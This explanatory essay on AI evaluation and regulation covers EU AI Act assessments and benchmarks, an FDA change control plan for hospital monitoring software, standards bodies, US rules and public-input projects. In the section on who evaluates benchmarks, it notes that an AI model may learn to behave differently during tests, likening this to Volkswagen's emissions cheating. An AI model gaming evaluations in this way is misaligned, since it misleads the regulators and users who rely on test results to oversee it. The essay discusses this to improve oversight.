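For most of the high-risk uses listed in the EU AI Act, including recruitment and credit scoring, Article 43 requires the provider to carry out the assessment itself. The provider then decides which changes to allow, chooses the tests and checks the results. Authorities can investigate later, but at the time of approval the provider is in much the same position as an agent that writes its own tests.

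### A change control plan, step by step

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews predetermined change control plans before medical devices go on sale. An approved plan lets a manufacturer update a device within stated limits without a new application each time. The FDA has had explicit legal authority to approve these plans since December 2022. Its guidance, completed in December 2024 and revised in August 2025, divides a plan into a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The changes can include updates that the software makes automatically.

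A hypothetical plan might cover software that monitors hospital patients' heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen level and warns nurses when a patient is about to deteriorate. The approved version catches 90% of these cases but raises too many false alarms.

1. The manufacturer describes the change it wants to make, which is retraining on new patient records to reduce false alarms. The software will keep the same inputs and purpose and will still be for adults only.
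2. It writes the protocol. This says where the new records will come from, how doctors will label them, how retraining will work and which hospitals' records the manufacturer will set aside for testing.
3. The protocol also sets the pass mark. False alarms must fall, and the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the share of cases caught must be at least 88%. The software must also meet minimum standards for men, women and patients over 75.
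4. The manufacturer assesses the risks, such as missing more emergencies while reducing false alarms, and explains how the tests would reveal them.
5. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device and approves both.
6. After each retraining, the manufacturer runs the tests. If the new version passes, it releases the update, tells hospitals what has changed and watches the results. If the version fails, the old one stays in use.
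7. To use the software on children, the manufacturer needs a new approval, however well it performs in the tests.

The result depends on the size of the test as well as the pass mark. A new version that catches 455 of 500 cases passes, because its rate is 91% and the lower end of its confidence interval is about 88.5%. A version that catches 182 of 200 has the same rate but fails, because the lower end is about 87%.

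The fixed minimum of 88% also prevents the slow decline that Guo's sealed audit allowed, where each version only had to perform almost as well as the one before. But if the manufacturer tests every update on the same patients, the results will become less reliable for the reasons that led Sun and colleagues to design REUSE. The plan should therefore specify when the manufacturer must collect new test cases.

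The manufacturer proposes the measure and runs the tests, while FDA staff decide in advance whether the measure is good enough. The manufacturer can appeal a refusal, but nurses and patients, who bear the consequences of missed emergencies and false alarms, have no comparable right to challenge the choice of 88%.

### Where the EU Act relies on benchmarks

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure. The provider's instructions must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. This gives buyers something to check, but a provider can still choose a flattering metric. The Commission must work with metrology bodies, which specialise in measurement, to encourage the development of benchmarks. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) interpret robustness as resilience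 against disruptions to a system's performance and identify legal challenges and shortcomings in the Act's provisions on it.

Benchmarks have a more direct legal effect on general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Under Article 51, a model has "systemic risk" if it is found to have high-impact capabilities using suitable methods, "including indicators and benchmarks". Its provider then has extra duties. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations). The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The criteria in Annex XIII include benchmark results, how well the model can learn new tasks, how autonomous it is and how many people use it.

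The calculation threshold is easy to apply but unsuitable for some self-learning systems because it counts only the operations used in training. A model trained with 0.9 × 10²⁵ operations stays below the threshold even if an agent then rewrites the model's harness and doubles its success rate. Benchmarks could detect that improvement, and according to Recital 111, they should be strong predictors of a model's generality and systemic risk.

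*Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, includes a proposal to combine the results of existing benchmarks through principal components analysis. This statistical method replaces many related scores with a few numbers that keep most of the differences between models. The Commission could then use a model's position on the resulting scale to decide whether the model has high-impact capabilities.

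This avoids choosing the weights by hand, but the weights depend on how scores vary together, not on how much harm an ability could do. If scores on five coding tests rise and fall together and scores on a sixth test, of deception, vary independently, the first component will mostly reflect coding. Choosing varied benchmarks reduces the problem, but someone still has to decide what counts as varied.

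A provider whose model meets the conditions can still argue that the model poses no systemic risk, and after a designation it can later ask the Commission to reconsider. The Commission chooses the measure and decides the case, and the company has the clearest right to contest the result.

### Technical standards and the delay to 2027

The Act leaves most technical details to harmonised standards, documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. According to the European Ombudsman, EU laws have set the essential requirements and standards have supplied the details since 1985. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, created a joint committee for AI in 2021. Its experts come from industry, society and academia and apply through their national standards bodies.

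Following a harmonised standard is voluntary but gives a company a large advantage. Once the EU's Official Journal lists the standard, authorities must presume that a compliant system meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they can prove otherwise. Some providers of biometric systems, such as facial recognition software, can also avoid an outside assessment if they apply the standards in full.

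The standards were late. The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Its reasons include the late standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

High-risk systems on the market before the relevant date must comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The first rule could be hard to apply to a system that has been learning for two years, since its provider may not be able to say when its design changed.

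### The democratic objection

Suppose a standard for facial recognition allows a false match rate of at most 1%. A system has a rate of 0.5% for 90% of the population and 5% for the other 10%. Its average is 0.95%, so it passes, although people in the smaller group are ten times as likely to be wrongly identified. It would fail if the standard applied the limit to each group separately. Engineers can measure both rates, but they can't determine by measurement how much inequality the law should permit.

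Voters didn't choose the committee that will settle such questions. Large companies can pay staff to attend years of meetings, while a charity for wrongly arrested people may struggle to send anyone. A complex standard can also keep small competitors out of the market. The public can't easily examine a standard that people have to buy. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that there was an overriding public interest in giving access to harmonised standards.

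Standards bodies still have important advantages. A parliament could not write good test procedures for every kind of camera and medical device. Standards committees can include people who know how products fail, and they can revise a standard without a new law. A company that dislikes the standard can show in another way that it complies with the law. Member states and the European Parliament can formally object to a harmonised standard, though a person harmed by a system that meets it has no such right.

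Ideally, elected lawmakers would decide questions of value and standards bodies would decide how to measure the result. In this example, lawmakers would decide whether the limit applies on average or to each group, and the committee would specify the photographs, the sample size and the margin of error. This will not always be possible, because some choices of value become apparent only when experts begin to write a test. A committee that finds such a choice could publish the options and ask lawmakers to decide.

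### When evaluations borrow the authority of standards

Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, argue that AI companies and governments often talk about evaluations as if they were standards. The paper uses a definition from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which describes a standard as an agreed way to carry out a technical process, developed by experts and typically approved by a recognised professional body. An AI benchmark, however, can come from one company or research group that has consulted no one else.

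In other technical fields, people first agree on a standard and then evaluate products against it. In AI, Abdu and Jacobs say, the evaluation usually comes first and takes the place of the agreement. A company that wants to show its model is "safe" can choose from many tests, or write its own, without anyone first agreeing on what level of safety the public should expect.

In their view, this language hides two transfers of authority. Questions about child safety, elections or discrimination start to look like technical problems, so AI engineers replace experts in those subjects. A company that creates an evaluation also appears qualified to set policy, although it has shown only that it can write a test. They quote the ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit behind ARC-AGI-3, which openly describes benchmarks as "both technical tools and diplomatic levers".

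Calls for better measurement can also delay regulation. Abdu and Jacobs cite Senate testimony by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said that AI testing was much less developed than the testing of aeroplanes and cars and asked for more funding for measurement. They read this as a case for putting technical research, much of it by industry, ahead of regulation. But Amodei's claim about testing can be true even if it suits his company, and the faults in SWE-bench and FrontierMath support it.

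Abdu and Jacobs want standards to be agreed before evaluations, with both experts in the relevant harms and the people affected taking part. But researchers can develop trial benchmarks first, as long as nobody treats a trial score as proof that a product is acceptable. If lawmakers set a limit on false medical advice before anyone has tried to measure it, they may choose one that no test can check.

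Copying the procedures of standards bodies wouldn't be enough either. Abdu and Jacobs acknowledge that industry has often had too much influence in those bodies too, and that from around the 1980s small groups of companies set some standards themselves to avoid slower negotiations with other interests. Their essay analyzes language and history, so it doesn't measure how often calling an evaluation a standard changes a policy.

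### US arrangements outside medicine

The United States has no general equivalent of the EU AI Act. In June 2025, the Department of Commerce turned NIST's AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Evaluations are a central part of its work.

In January 2026, NIST published draft guidance, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, on choosing a benchmark that suits an evaluation's purpose, running it and reporting the results. The evaluator chooses the measure, and nobody has to check whether the evaluator followed the guidance. Anyone could comment on the draft, but commenting did not let them contest a particular company's score. A buyer could still require a seller to follow the guidance by writing it into their contract.

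California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, is binding but lets companies choose their own measures. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe. Before releasing a new model, they must summarise their assessments and say to what extent outside evaluators took part. As passed, the law did not require an independent audit. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and the law protects certain employees who report dangers.

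Under this law, a developer with a weak threshold may be safer from penalties than one with a strict threshold that it fails to meet. Publishing the frameworks reduces this problem, because journalists and competitors can compare them and criticise the weakest. An auditor could catch a company that breaks its own rules, but an audit would not correct a bad measure unless the auditor may also question those rules.

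The White House accord of September 2026 has the same weakness and less legal force. According to the Associated Press, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a voluntary agreement that covers internal controls and checks by an external auditor and a board committee. The reported terms do not include a common benchmark, so each company can presumably decide what its auditor measures. Since the accord isn't legally enforceable, a member of the public who thinks a company has chosen the wrong test can complain but cannot demand a different one.

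### Asking the public

A developer or regulator can also ask the public what a system should aim for. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, tried this in an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. The "constitution" is a list of principles that a model uses to judge answers during training, so it is part of the training reward.

About 1,000 American adults, selected to reflect the population in age, sex, income and region, took part online. They voted on proposed principles and could add their own. The software, Polis, sorted people into groups by how they voted, and the researchers favoured statements with support across the groups. If a of the n votes in a group are in favour, the group's estimated level of agreement is (a + 1)/(n + 2). The statement's score is the product over all groups:

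$$C = \prod_g \frac{a_g + 1}{n_g + 2}$$

Suppose one group has 900 people and another has 100. A statement with 90% support in the first and 10% in the second has 82% support overall, but it scores only about 0.10. A statement with 65% support in both groups scores about 0.42. This protects small groups from being outvoted, although it gives each of their members more influence. (The problems of combining people's views therefore remain.)

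Anthropic's researchers merged similar statements, rewrote them in the form training required, and trained one model on the public's principles and another on the company's. The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories. Anthropic later took a principle on respect for disability rights from this research and added it to the constitution of its Claude 3 models.

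OpenAI used more specific questions in *Collective alignment*, a project it published in August 2025. Over 1,000 people from many countries ranked possible answers to requests that raised questions of value, and explained their choices. Researchers compared these rankings with the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, and turned some of the disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI adopted some and rejected others. The immediate change was to the Model Spec, which OpenAI uses to guide training.

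A benchmark designer can learn more from how people rank specific answers than from the general principles they support. People who agree that an assistant should be impartial may still disagree about whether a particular reply about abortion is impartial. But specific cases apply to fewer requests than principles do, so the developer has to decide how to apply the rankings to other requests.

Both projects give some evidence that public input can change what a company trains a model to do. They are much weaker evidence that the public authorised the result, because the companies chose the questions and the participants, and kept the final decision. A regulator could give participants more power by publishing their recommendations before it decides, explaining each rejection in writing, and letting the same people examine the finished test. Participants might then notice that a standard they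 supported, such as "respect users' choices", had become a score for agreeing with whatever users say.

### Who evaluates the benchmarks?

A good benchmark approved through a public process can still stop working later. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, a 2026 article by Urs Gasser, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Fabienne Marco in *Issues in Science and Technology*, proposes that benchmarking institutions should themselves face regular scrutiny. The article compares AI testing with Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, in which engineers wrote software that recognised a test and changed how the car ran. An AI model may learn to behave differently during tests without anyone telling it to.

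Gasser and colleagues recommend using several measures, each covering one aspect of a system, instead of a single overall score. A hiring system, for example, could have separate tests of how well it identifies suitable candidates, whether it selects different groups at equal rates, and whether its performance holds for applicants from other settings. Separate results would let a committee see where these measures conflict, though it would still have to decide how to weigh them.

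They also want oversight bodies to check continually whether scores still track what people care about. The warning signs include a sudden rise to near-perfect scores, very similar results from all the leading systems, test items in the training data, and better scores without better results in use. Every major evaluation framework would have a sunset clause, so that nobody could use its benchmarks after a set date unless a new review confirmed them. Evaluators with different incentives would take part, so that no single interest controlled the outcome.

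Regulators often lack the information they need to check a system's results in use. Gasser and colleagues cite a March 2026 NIST report, which found that monitoring after release is much less developed than testing before it. The report lists six things to monitor, including how well a system works, its security and how people interact with it.

The article overstates what the FDA's change control plans do when it presents them as an evaluation framework that revises itself. In the invented hospital plan, the software changes, but the 88% pass mark stays the same until the manufacturer or the FDA reopens it. The EU Act comes closer in one respect, because Article 51 requires the Commission to update its thresholds and supplement its benchmarks when changes in technology make this necessary. But it sets no expiry date, so an outdated benchmark would stay in force until the Commission acted.

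The evidence does not support Gasser and colleagues' view that benchmarks inevitably decay under pressure. ImageNet still ranked models in much the same order after years of use, and a sealed test that returns little information can last a long time. How fast a benchmark decays depends on how often developers use it and what they can see. A regulator could therefore base the timing of a review on the number of systems tested as well as the time elapsed.

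They would also rather specify how people decide on a target than set one in advance. But a hospital needs to know promptly whether it may switch on a new version of its software. A regulator can keep the pass mark fixed between reviews and give people outside the benchmarking body a way to have it reconsidered.

Suppose a regulator tests software that sorts emergency patients by urgency. In the first year, products score between 70 and 95, and those with higher scores miss fewer urgent cases in real hospitals. Two years later, every product scores between 97 and 99, but the number of urgent cases missed still ranges from one to six per thousand. The test no longer distinguishes good products from bad ones, so the regulator should let it expire.

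Someone has to check the reviewers too, but this doesn't require ever more committees. Hospitals can publish how many urgent cases their software missed, and outside researchers can compare those figures with the test scores. The regulator also needs a rule for products that passed the old test. It could let hospitals keep using those with good records while the makers prepare for the new test, and immediately suspend the product that misses six cases per thousand.
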